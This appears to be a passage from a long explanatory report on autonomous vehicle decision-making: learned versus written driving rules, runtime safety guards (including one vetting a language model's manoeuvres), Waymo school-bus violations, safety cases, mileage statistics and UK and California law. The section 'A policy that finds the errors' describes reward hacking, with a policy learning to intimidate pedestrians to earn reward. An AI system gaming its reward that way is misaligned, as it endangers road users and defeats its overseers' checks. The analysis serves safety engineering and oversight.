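Yang and colleagues found further support for the principles when they trained two agents by reinforcement learning, with the same inputs and network design. The first earned reward for its own score and progress. The second lost reward for high entropy and for angles that didn't add up to 90°, and gained some when the combined outcome improved. The second agent's estimated collision risk settled at about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the first, and it had the highest combined score of all ten programs in the final tournament. But its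 reward also gave collision risk twice the weight, so part of the improvement may not be due to the principles.

The experiment favours a mixture of learning and rules, in which people use data to find out what matters and then state it explicitly. Yang and colleagues found the principles by analysing human play, then wrote them down as instructions. Both the 5.27 threshold and the network that calculates entropy come from the data on human play. Engineers would have been unlikely to guess the threshold, and the imitators had the same recordings but did worse.

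### From two players to a crowded intersection

The game leaves out most of what makes the left turn hard. The players had no traffic lights, no right of way and nobody behind them. A round ended as soon as one player had crossed, so the other lost nothing by waiting. The penalty for a collision was a number on a screen. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program, and knowing could have changed how they played.

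The principle about advantage also has a limit. When Yang and colleagues had each network play against a copy of itself, the networks without this principle scored worse, because two copies of the same network need some difference between them to settle who goes first. The players in the game always differed, since one was a vehicle and the other a pedestrian. Four cars that reach an all-way stop at the same time may have no such difference.

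With a third road user, the principles can also conflict. If the pedestrian steps onto the crossing after the self-driving car has begun its left turn, slowing down yields to the pedestrian but leaves the car blocking an oncoming driver. The 90° target applies to two road users at a time and doesn't determine which pair matters more.

A developer could write a rule that makes the car wait until both the oncoming lane and the crossing are clear. Or researchers could add a third player to the game, so that it involves a car, an oncoming driver and a pedestrian, with a penalty for every second of delay. They could then see what people do and check whether the same three principles still distinguish good rounds from bad ones.

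## What can go wrong when a learned criterion replaces a rule, and can a guard catch it?

A learned criterion can fail in ways that do more harm on a real street than in a two-player game. Developers usually add a runtime guard that can veto a bad manoeuvre, but it catches some kinds of failure much better than others.

### Common conduct learned as right conduct

Wang, Fernandez and Stiller, in *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, counted several kinds of bad driving in recordings of German intersections and roundabouts. In 17.1% of 11,081 crossings, drivers went ahead when RSS would have required them to wait. Of 19,671 vehicles, 4.8% broke the speed limit by more than 20%. A policy that imitated all of these drivers equally would learn from this bad driving as if it were good.

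Engineers can make the same mistake without using a learned criterion. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a test version of its driver-assistance software could let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla had designed this as a feature. According to its recall filing, the feature worked only when the software detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Many human drivers do the same at empty intersections, and Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature. The company still had to switch it off because the law requires a full stop.

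So written rules can have the same fault. But Tesla's engineers had written down the conditions for a rolling stop, and a regulator could read them and object. If a network had learned to make rolling stops from recordings, there would be no such list, and someone would have had to notice the cars rolling through stops.

A guard that checked only for collisions would have approved nearly all of these rolling stops, since the feature operated only when nobody seemed to be nearby. To catch them, the guard has to check that the car obeys the stop-sign rule.

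### Duties that seldom come up

Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights turn off. Most recorded minutes of driving contain no such bus. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on a million comparisons, of which 20 involve a stopped school bus. If the model gets all 20 wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.002 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice.

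In *SanDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) found a similar weakness when they compared language models' driving choices with those of recorded drivers. The model's first choice matched the human's 51.8% of the time when the human held a steady speed, the most common action, but 0.0% of the time when the human moved into the right-hand lane, which happened in about one recording in 200. Rarity explains only part of this, because the figures include models never trained on driving data. Stopping made up 0.0% of the labelled actions in both sets of recordings, so a model trained on them would see almost no examples of the stop that a school bus requires.

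Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to stay stopped for school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened the first investigation that October, after media reports. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

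Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025, all of which had the updated software by then. But CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that, after earlier updates, the Austin school district had recorded five illegal school bus passings in November and another on 1 December. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes one more on 25 March 2026, while children were boarding.

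An incident in January 2026 shows how other drivers' behaviour can make a self-driving car less likely to follow the law. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin, but other vehicles then drove past the bus. This prompted the car's software to send a remote worker a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, acting as the human check, wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus. The other drivers were breaking the law, but the software seems to have treated their behaviour as a reason to doubt that the law applied.

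Regulators have not yet found the cause. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 cars to look for the causes of the violations since the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, has not determined a probable cause either. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months. Thin training data could explain the violations, but so could a badly written exception or a failure to see the lights.

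Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, so the cars probably met few stopped school buses for part of that time.

Red lights are a different case, because ordinary recordings are full of drivers stopping for them. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the company's driving software had run red lights or entered opposing lanes. A human driver has to supervise this software, so it isn't an automated driving system as defined here. By December 2025 the agency knew of about 80 reported violations and was still asking Tesla for data. Several of the red-light incidents happened at a single intersection in Maryland, which suggests a local problem, such as an unusual signal layout. The investigation is open and has not found that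 the software was defective.

### The same car in another city

A policy can also face familiar duties among drivers who behave differently from those it learned from. Suppose that in one city nine out of ten oncoming drivers slow down when a turning car creeps forward, and the policy has learned to start its turn whenever the chance of having to abandon it is below 20%. The chance in that city is 10%, so the car goes. In a second city, only four in ten drivers slow down. The policy still predicts a 10% chance, so the car starts its turns but has to brake halfway through six out of ten.

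A change in how people behave is harder to detect than a new road layout. Wang, Fernandez and Stiller trained their Karlsruhe policy on four intersections and three roundabouts, then tested it on 552 vehicles at a German roundabout it hadn't seen. It stayed as close to the human drivers' paths there as it had at the familiar roundabouts. But the researchers warn that its predictions could be badly wrong where people behave differently, such as in another country.

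A developer could at least notice the problem early by comparing predicted and actual abandoned turns. If the policy predicts it will abandon two turns in 20 and has to abandon 12, its predictions are wrong for that city. This check would need a safety driver aboard, since each abandoned turn leaves a car in the oncoming lane.

### A policy that finds the errors

Reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the highest score, and that score is often partly due to error in the reward model. Suppose a planner generates 100 equally good manoeuvres, and the reward model's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 too high on average. With 1,000 manoeuvres, it will be about 3.2 too high, so considering more manoeuvres makes the highest score less trustworthy.

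In practice, a reward model's errors are rarely random, which makes them easier to exploit. Raters might prefer turns in which the pedestrian stays calmly on the kerb, and the reward model might learn to score such turns highly. A policy trained in simulation could then learn to edge towards pedestrians to keep them on the kerb, earning more reward by intimidating people who had the right to cross.

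The error can also be in the simulated people. The Karlsruhe planner predicts whether a pedestrian will step onto a crossing with the formula

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = 0.75a − 0.5n − 1.5(1 − v/L) − 2.

Here a is the approaching car's acceleration, n is the acceleration it needs to stop before the crossing, v is its speed and L is the speed limit. For a car that has already stopped, a, n and v are all zero, so z is −3.5 and P is 3%, which means almost nobody would walk in front of a stationary car. The formula probably contains a misprint. Reversing the sign of z gives 97%, and in the researchers' tests the car brakes early because the simulated pedestrian then crosses sooner. But if the software had contained the same error, the policy could have learned that stopping for pedestrians achieves nothing.

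### Data that the cars have changed

Once driverless cars are common, the recordings will include their behaviour too. Suppose 80% of human drivers creep forward on green and robotaxis never do. If a quarter of the cars turning left are robotaxis, the recorded share of cars that creep falls to 60%. Under the formula Aurora uses, the reward advantage of creeping drops from about 1.4 to 0.4, even though human drivers behave as before.

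People may also adapt to the cars. A driver who has learned that robotaxis hesitate at an all-way stop may start going first. If many drivers do this, the recordings will show robotaxis going second. A policy retrained on those recordings will predict more confidently that other drivers will go first, so it will wait more often, which gives drivers more reason to go first.

Developers can reduce the first effect by leaving their own cars out of the data. The second is harder to remove, because the human drivers in the recordings are already responding to the robotaxis. Old recordings avoid the problem but go out of date when the law or the street changes. A written yielding rule doesn't drift in this way, though it can still stop matching what people expect.

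### Letting the learned part choose only among safe options

In the Karlsruhe design by Wang and colleagues, the guard comes before the learned choice. An extended version of RSS first determines whether the car may enter the intersection, and the learned part chooses only how the car approaches while it can't yet enter. The team criticises the more common arrangement, in which a policy picks a manoeuvre and a safety layer then overrides it, because sudden overrides make the driving less smooth.

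The guard divides the road into conflict zones, the areas where the car's path meets someone else's. When the car must yield, it has to satisfy at least one of these conditions for a zone where the paths cross:

- It can still stop before the zone.
- The vehicle with priority is far enough away to stop with only gentle braking.
- The car can clear the zone at least 0.5 s before the other vehicle could arrive, even if that vehicle accelerates as hard as the guard assumes it can.

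The guard assumes pedestrians can instantly reach 5.02 m/s, a fast run. If the vehicle ahead might stop just past the zone, or someone might step onto a crossing there, the car also has to allow for getting stuck in the zone.

While it waits for permission to go, the car can brake normally, brake early or approach fast and brake late. For each option it runs 500 short simulations, which together take about 80 ms on a laptop. The simulations estimate progress, comfort, risk and the effect on others, and the car picks the option with the highest weighted score. The weights are learned from 20,240 recorded moments, and engineers can read them to see what the policy has learned. Progress and risk matter far more than comfort.

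The table shows simulated results for 824 vehicles at an intersection where buildings and parked cars block the view. Harsh braking means the car had to use nearly its full braking power.

| Approach | Average speed | Harsh braking | Average distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always normal | 5.33 m/s | 2.5% | 9.98 m |
| Always fast | 5.86 m/s | 30.3% | 9.38 m |
| Learned choice | 5.66 m/s | 7.3% | 9.51 m |

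The learned choice is a sensible compromise here because it recovers more than half of the lost speed with a quarter of the harsh braking. At intersections with a clearer view, however, the fixed normal approach stayed closer to human driving (8.46 m) than the learned one (9.94 m).

These results come from simulation, and the safety proof holds only if the sensors are roughly accurate and other people stay within the assumed limits. When the researchers checked the simulator, they still counted about one collision for every 20 cars simulated, which they attribute mostly to edge cases such as inaccurate vehicle outlines. *High-level Decision Making under Safety Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2024) reports that the key part of the system has also run on experimental cars, on a test track and on public roads.

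The guard's 0.5 s clearance repeats the first failure in this section. A clearance of 0 s would be enough to avoid a crash, but Wang and colleagues wanted drivers with priority not to feel endangered. They chose 0.5 s because 81.4% of drivers in 4,057 recorded crossings had left more than that. That percentage measures what crossing drivers do, but the drivers whose path they crossed might have wanted a full second, which only 61.6% left.

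### Learning what others can be assumed to do

A guard that allows for everything another car could physically do is very cautious. A car in the next lane could always swerve, so driving beside it would count as unsafe. Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, try to learn a narrower set of possibilities from data.

They start from the assumption that reasonable drivers don't put themselves in positions where a crash is unavoidable. In its simplest form, this becomes a limit on how fast a driver closes a gap:

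closing speed ≤ k × gap

With k = 0.5 per second, a driver 20 m from an obstacle may approach it at up to 10 m/s, and one 10 m away at up to 5 m/s. Training searches for a limit that fits tightly around recorded collision-free driving. The full version also limits acceleration, because a driver controls it directly.

The second step is a calculation called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It treats two cars as opponents in a game, one trying to avoid a collision and the other trying to cause one, and finds every position from which the first car can't be sure of avoiding a collision. Leung and colleagues let the second car make only moves within the learned limit. The result is a map of unsafe positions that a car can check quickly while driving.

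The test used highway traffic and looked 2 s ahead. The standard calculation, with no limit on the other car, marked 10.9% of the tested combinations of position, speed and direction as unsafe, compared with 9.8% for the learned version. The reduction is small but useful, because much of it comes from cars travelling side by side in their own lanes.

In collision-free recordings from a Los Angeles freeway, both versions still marked the closest encounters as unsafe, with nearly identical scores. So the learned limit made the guard less cautious mainly where there was little danger anyway. That is reassuring about safety, but the learned limit helps less at an intersection, where the close encounters are the ones that delay a car.

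Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the assurance fails if someone behaves outside the learned limit, and they suggest adding a detector for unusual behaviour. The method also handles cars only two at a time, whereas a left turn can involve an oncoming driver and a pedestrian at once. A limit learned in one city can also be wrong in another, so the guard is subject to the same distribution shift as the policy it checks.

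### Checking a language model's choices

SanDRA applies a guard to a language model, which receives a written description of the scene and returns three manoeuvres in order of preference. A program turns each manoeuvre into a temporal-logic formula and computes every position the car could reach over the next few seconds while carrying it out and staying clear of other road users. If no such position exists at some moment, the program rejects the manoeuvre and tries the next. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a stop.

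The guarantee depends on whether the program considers only the most likely paths of other vehicles or allows for every movement within set limits. Lin and colleagues tested both approaches in a highway simulator and compared them with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver. The table gives results for a dense four-lane road, with 30 runs per row.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps with fail-safe braking | Distance in successful runs |
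|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | none available | 94.8 m |
| SanDRA, most likely paths | 73.3% | 6.8% | 93.7 m |
| SanDRA, all movements within limits | 100% | 7.4% | 88.6 m |
| The same, plus three traffic rules | 100% | 26.9% | 70.1 m |

Allowing for all movements prevented every collision and only slightly reduced the distance driven. This is good evidence that a guard can make an unreliable planner much safer, at least on a simulated highway. Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance far more, partly because the simulator often started the cars too close together and they had to brake to restore a legal gap.

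Lin and colleagues also tried putting the rules into the language model's instructions, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the guard to enforce them. The guard's check took 0.033 s on average, while the larger language model, GPT-4o, took 5.56 s, long enough for an oncoming car at 13 m/s to travel 72 m. A much smaller model averaged 0.67 s, which is more practical.

In one test, a car instructed to drive faster approached a signalised intersection. The guard rejected the model's first two choices because both led to a collision. It accepted the third, slowing down in the same lane, but rejected that too once the researchers added the traffic rules. One rule required a safe distance, which the car was going too fast to restore without braking abruptly, and another forbade abrupt braking without a reason. No manoeuvre satisfied both rules, so the car stopped.

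### When waiting is the wrong act

Stopping works as a last resort on a highway because a car can usually slow down safely behind the one in front. When SanDRA allows for all possible movements, it looks only 1.6 s ahead and relies on the fail-safe plan after that. A left turn takes about 5 s. A car that stops halfway through is in the path of oncoming traffic, so a guard has to check the whole turn before the car starts.

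The Karlsruhe guard does this, but its result depends on the assumptions built into it about the oncoming driver. The table applies the guard's conditions to the left turn with no arrow, using invented limits. The oncoming car is travelling at 13 m/s, and the distances in the first two rows include the 0.5 s clearance.

| What the guard assumes about the oncoming driver | Distance needed from the line (5 s turn) | Distance needed after creeping forward (3 s turn) |
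|---|---|---|
| Keeps to 13 m/s | 72 m | 46 m |
| May accelerate at 3 m/s² to 17 m/s | 91 m | 57 m |
| Responds in 1 s and brakes gently at 2 m/s² | 55 m | 55 m |

If the oncoming cars are 52 m apart, only one of these six combinations lets the car go, the one in which it creeps forward first and then assumes the oncoming driver won't speed up. That assumption is empirical, and the guard can't verify it before the turn begins. A stricter assumption makes the guard safer but leaves the car waiting.

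Pedestrians add to the wait. If there is no room to stop between the oncoming lane and the crossing, the car must be clear of the crossing before anyone could reach it. A pedestrian moving at 5.02 m/s covers about 28 m in 5.5 s. On a busy corner there may always be someone within that distance, in which case the guard would never let the car start from the line.

A car can wait at the line indefinitely and still pass every check in these designs. A guard enforces rules such as "never enter unless the zone will be clear", which a car can break at a particular moment. Waiting never breaks the rule "eventually turn left" at any particular moment, because the car might still turn later. In the Karlsruhe team's simulated left turn, the learned and fixed policies approached differently, but all of them went through only once the intersection was clear, and they made similar progress. The learned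 part did not control whether the car accepted a tighter gap. The design lets a car creep forward at 1 m/s to break a deadlock, but only one caused by a blocked view.

A developer could add a deadline, such as turning within 60 s. If no gap passes the other checks by then, the guard can't satisfy both the deadline and those checks, so it needs a priority order, as in a rulebook. For an ordinary left turn, the car could give up and take another route. If an ambulance is behind it and the light ahead is red, the car may have no other route, and a guard that checks only for collisions and red-light violations will keep approving the decision to wait.

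## What evidence would show the car is safe enough, and what does the law ask for?

A runtime guard checks one manoeuvre at a time. Before a car can carry passengers, its developer also has to persuade a regulator that the whole system is safe enough, usually with a safety case. In a safety case, the developer makes a claim, such as "this car turns left safely at the intersections on its map", then provides evidence and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim.

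### A safety case for the left turn

For the left turn with no arrow, a small part of a safety case might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects every oncoming vehicle within 91 m | Recordings in which a separate instrument measured the distances | A missed vehicle within 91 m |
| It starts only if it can clear the oncoming lane at least 0.5 s before anyone arrives | Track tests and simulated turns | A turn with less than 0.5 s to spare |
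| It stays off the crossing while a pedestrian could reach its path | Track tests with dummies, simulated turns | A turn in which the two could have met |
| It waits where other road users think it should | Scores from a learned criterion | Unclear |

The argument is the reasoning for why the claims together are enough. If the car detects every vehicle that could arrive during a 5 s turn, and starts only when it can clear the lane in time, no oncoming vehicle should hit it. This holds only if oncoming drivers accelerate no harder than the 3 m/s² assumed in the 91 m figure. That assumption is another claim, so it needs evidence too, such as recordings of how hard drivers accelerate towards a green light.

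The first three claims have clear pass marks. An engineer who finds a turn with 0.3 s to spare knows that the car has failed and which requirement it broke. A Chinese method for testing compliance with traffic rules takes this approach much further, with 398 evaluation criteria for 12 core driving tasks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*.

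A written rule provides a pass mark only if it is specific. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote a driving rule calling for "respect and kindness to other road users" from ISO 39003, an international standard on the ethics of automated vehicles. They find that such principles offer little practical guidance. A specific rule can also set the wrong number, so a car could pass all 398 criteria and still annoy other road users.

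### Where the argument breaks

In the last row of the table, the evidence is a score from a learned criterion. Suppose the car creeps forward and the reward model gives the manoeuvre a score of 2.5. To conclude that the car waited in an acceptable place, the developer has to show that 2.5 is high enough and that high scores indicate acceptable driving. With a written rule, the developer wouldn't have to show either, because the rule defines what is acceptable.

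#### A threshold

Reward models trained on paired comparisons produce only relative scores, so a fixed threshold can mean something different after the model is retrained. Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and retraining raises every score by 1. A turn that used to fail with 1.2 now passes with 2.2, although people's opinion of the turn has not changed.

A developer can avoid this by choosing a reference clip that a panel judged barely acceptable and requiring every turn to score at least as high as that clip. If retraining raises all the scores, the clip's score rises too. The panel still has to decide what is barely acceptable, and drivers and pedestrians may choose different clips.

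#### A validation of its own

The developer also has to check the scores against judgements not used in training. Suppose a new panel watches 1,000 left turns and finds 900 acceptable and 100 unacceptable. The table shows how two thresholds might perform.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable turns that pass | 855 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Unacceptable turns that pass | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
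| Share of passing turns that are unacceptable | 2.3% | 0.7% |

The higher threshold lets through fewer bad turns but rejects 180 good ones, so a car that used it to choose manoeuvres would wait more often. Which threshold is better depends on how bad the 20 turns are. The lower one may be fine if they only delay someone, but even five may be too many if they make pedestrians jump back.

A shared set of test scenes would make this easier for outsiders to check. Tandon and colleagues describe IEEE P3474, a draft standard that proposes typical interactions, such as an ambiguous right of way, and ways to measure whether people can understand and predict the car's behaviour. This could help with empirical expectations, but people don't always approve of a turn they can predict.

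#### A cause for each failure

When a car enters an intersection against an officer's order, a written rule lets an engineer find the moment when the car moved without the officer's signal to go. The engineer can then check whether the rule was badly written or the car lost track of the officer.

Suppose a turn scores 2.1, just above the threshold, but makes a pedestrian jump back. The car hasn't broken any written requirement. The error in the score could come from too few pedestrians among the raters, a camera angle that hid the pedestrian's reaction, or a model that gives too much weight to delay. Retraining may correct this score but make the scores for other turns less accurate.

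Developers therefore have a reason to prefer a readable criterion, such as the weighted sum in the Reasonable Crowd study, even if a network matches people's judgements slightly better.

#### A version history

A test result means little unless the developer can identify the scoring model, threshold and driving software that produced it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, requires an identifier for the approved driving software. Whenever the car has to record an event, such as a collision or the start of an emergency manoeuvre, the record must also identify the software version.

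That helps investigators examine software on the car. But the identifier covers the automated driving system, so it may not cover a scoring model that runs only in the developer's offices. The developer would need to keep a separate history for that model, including who the raters were and what question they answered.

### Grading a car with the model that trained it

Suppose there are 100 kinds of bad left turn, and a reward model recognises 80 of them. A policy trained with the model learns to avoid those 80. If the developer then tests the policy with the same model, the test will find no faults, because the only ones left are the 20 kinds the model can't recognise.

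A different model that also misses 20 kinds of bad turn could still catch many of the 20 that the first one misses. It would catch about 16 of them if its misses were unrelated to the first model's, and 10 if half of its misses were the same. So an independent grader doesn't have to be more accurate than the training model, as long as it makes different mistakes.

Independent checks are hard to build. Two networks trained on the same recordings, or on ratings from the same people, will probably share many errors. Waymo's Critic has a similar weakness, because it shares an underlying model with the software it evaluates. Better checks would use new raters, recordings from other intersections, or measurements that don't rely on ratings, such as how often pedestrians step back when the car approaches.

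### What the standards require of learned parts

Three technical standards are especially relevant. UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, and its third edition dates from 2023. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must cover, including how the developer trained and tested any machine-learning parts. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements in service that can show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true.

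ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera misses a cyclist in low sun. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from the ones they find, and argue that the risk from those they haven't found is small enough. A reward model that gives a frightening turn a high score is a problem of this kind, since the software is doing what it was trained to do.

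ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, is the most specific about learned parts. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It covers an AI component's safety requirements, data management, testing, and monitoring after release. For a reward model, following it would include showing that the rated clips cover the intersections where the car will drive.

These documents are useful for finding missing work, such as a model with no plan for retraining. But they mostly govern how developers build, test and argue for a system, and don't set a threshold for an acceptable left turn. A developer could follow all three and still choose a threshold that pedestrians dislike.

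### How many miles would be enough?

A simpler approach would be to drive until the crash record speaks for itself. Suppose deaths happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

P(no deaths) = exp(−r·n).

If a death rate of r per mile would give less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a death, a clean record over those miles is good evidence that the true rate is lower than r. Setting that chance equal to 0.05 gives r = ln(20)/n, so after n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n.

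Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States, which gives

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would fall short of this requirement even if no one had died. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles.

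Good cars can easily fail this test. The table shows the chance that a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death.

| The fleet's true death rate | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| A tenth of the human rate | 74% |

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would therefore fail about four times out of five.

Small fleets also take a long time to accumulate the miles. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, an EU scheme that exempts fully automated vehicles from some approval rules covers at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 3.7 years to reach 275 million miles.

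Less serious events can be tested in far fewer miles because they are more common. If human drivers have two crashes per million miles, 1.5 million miles without a crash is enough. For left turns, it is better to count turns than miles, since a fleet can drive millions of miles on roads where it hardly ever turns across traffic. If people have one injury crash in every million unprotected left turns, a fleet would have to make about 3 million such turns without an injury crash.

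California requires light-duty vehicles to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before the manufacturer applies for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Even with no deaths in 50,000 miles, the upper bound on the death rate is about 5,500 times the human rate. That much driving can reveal that a car regularly stalls at intersections, but it can't establish that the car is unlikely to kill anyone. California also requires a safety case.

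The same calculation applies to a learned score. If a reward model correctly scores all 20 school-bus clips in a test set, its error rate on such scenes could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would require about 300 clips without an error.

### What a software update does to the record

The calculation assumes that the car stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, so each version drives 30 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound for any one version is 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. The fleet would pass 275 million miles in just over a year, but those miles would be spread across nine or ten versions of the software.

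Most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so much of the evidence from miles driven before an update is still useful. If engineers change only how long the car waits after an officer's signal, its record on freeways is probably still good evidence. The developer has to argue that the change couldn't affect the driving that the older evidence covers, and then rerun any tests whose results could change.

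That argument is easier to make for a written rule, because an engineer can often find every part of the program that uses the rule. Retraining a network can change its behaviour in scenes unrelated to the intended change, so the developer has to repeat a much wider set of tests. If the reward model has changed too, some turns that passed before may no longer pass, so the developer should score the old turns again.

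Updates also make it hard to tell when a problem has been fixed. If a car used to pass stopped school buses about once in 100 encounters, it would take around 300 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the new software's rate is lower. A city fleet that meets 10 stopped school buses a week would need 30 school weeks to reach that number.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on waiting for crashes

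Developers can use several other kinds of evidence, each suited to a different part of the safety case.

In a scenario test, engineers choose the difficult situations instead of waiting for them to occur. For a left turn, they might vary the gap, the oncoming car's speed, the pedestrian's position, the lighting, the weather and the time left on green. With five values for each, there are 15,625 combinations, and a simulator can repeat them all for every software version. If the car fails only when the pedestrian starts behind a parked van, the engineers know which situation to investigate.

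Scenario tests can't cover situations that nobody thought of. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that, under new UN rules, regulators will audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. But the team writing the tests might not foresee a passer-by in a yellow vest waving cars through a red light unless they had read about such a case.

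Simulation results also depend on how the simulated people behave. If simulated oncoming drivers respond in 0.8 s and real ones take 1.5 s, a real driver at 13 m/s travels another 9 m before braking, and some turns that looked safe in simulation will end in crashes. The European Commission's regulation therefore requires manufacturers to assess the credibility of their simulations and report how uncertain the results are. Comparing the same turns in simulation and on a test track is a good start, although people on a test track know they are taking part in a test and may behave differently.

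Reference drivers provide a pass mark for the last few seconds before a possible crash. Waymo describes its ReD model as fully automated, so a developer could run it on thousands of test scenarios and repeat the comparison after every update. But a collision benchmark can't show whether the car should have crept forward at all, or whether it waited so long that the driver behind went round it.

Of these, only monitoring covers what happens after release. Suppose the safety case assumes that oncoming drivers accelerate harder than 3 m/s² in no more than one turn in 1,000. In 4,000 turns, the developer should expect at most about four such cases. If the cars have recorded 12, the assumption is probably wrong, and the developer can change the guard before anyone gets hurt.

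A developer can check only the assumptions that its records cover. The EU regulation lists events that the car must log, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres and aborted lane changes, but not sitting through an entire green light. California's 2026 rules come closer to covering this, because they require companies to report vehicle immobilisations, hard braking and miles travelled. Outsiders could then calculate how often cars get stuck per mile, but they would need a count of intersections to calculate how often cars get stuck at them.

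### Britain: a careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes Britain's self-driving test if its maker intends it to drive itself and it can do so "safely and legally". The transport secretary decides whether it passes, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The government must write those principles to secure a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving.

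The principles are not yet final. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed ten draft principles in June. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the consultation ran until 9 September and that the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027. The department expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

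The draft describes how cars should behave but sets no numerical target. The department rejected a suggestion to require a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, partly because British deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car. Both problems arise because cars must drive a very large number of miles before their collision rate can be measured reliably.

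People in government workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous, and explained it by describing behaviour, such as anticipating hazards. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete version for automated lane keeping: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This gives testers real people to compare the car with. British agencies have similarly adapted the framework that driving examiners use. An examiner could judge whether a car waited in a sensible place, and would have to give a reason.

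The draft calls for cars to comply with traffic law and the Highway Code, and to behave in ways that other road users find predictable. If a developer uses data from human drivers to show that its car is safe, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey traffic rules. A reward model trained on every recorded driver, including those who roll through stop signs, would be poor evidence under that principle.

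Under the Act, a car counts as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so one infraction doesn't automatically make it fail this test. But a policy of breaking the same rule at every light would be hard to defend on that basis.

In Britain, where the equivalent turn is to the right, a car doesn't need this flexibility to creep forward. Rule 174 of the Highway Code already lets a driver enter a yellow box junction and wait there when only oncoming traffic or other right-turning vehicles prevent the turn, as the driver behind expects.

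Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard than "careful and competent". One warned that human drivers might respond more aggressively if automated cars seemed too cautious. The government chose the lower standard partly because it matches the planned UN rules and would delay deployment less. That choice is reasonable if deployed cars are safer than average drivers. The department expects they will be, based on American results, but acknowledges that those results may not apply in Britain.

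### California: the vehicle code, with an exception for safety

California's deployment regulations, in the 2022 wording that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote, let a self-driving car depart from the vehicle code only when safety requires it.

An unlawful turn wouldn't fall under this exception just because 90% of raters approved of it, since they might only want the car to save time. A learned score that combines safety with saved time therefore can't show that the exception applies. Separate safety ratings, like those in the PRESA experiment, would be more useful.

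The exception is harder to apply to an ambulance, because it covers the safety of the car's occupants and other road users, and the person who needs the ambulance may be at home. A developer could argue that getting out of the way also protects people on the road, since the crew would otherwise have to drive round the car into oncoming traffic.

The California DMV's 2026 rules set numerical limits for some expectations of this kind. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local emergency officials send an electronic order to clear an area, the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Both requirements address failures that occurred in Austin, and an investigator can check them without asking what a reasonable driver would have done.

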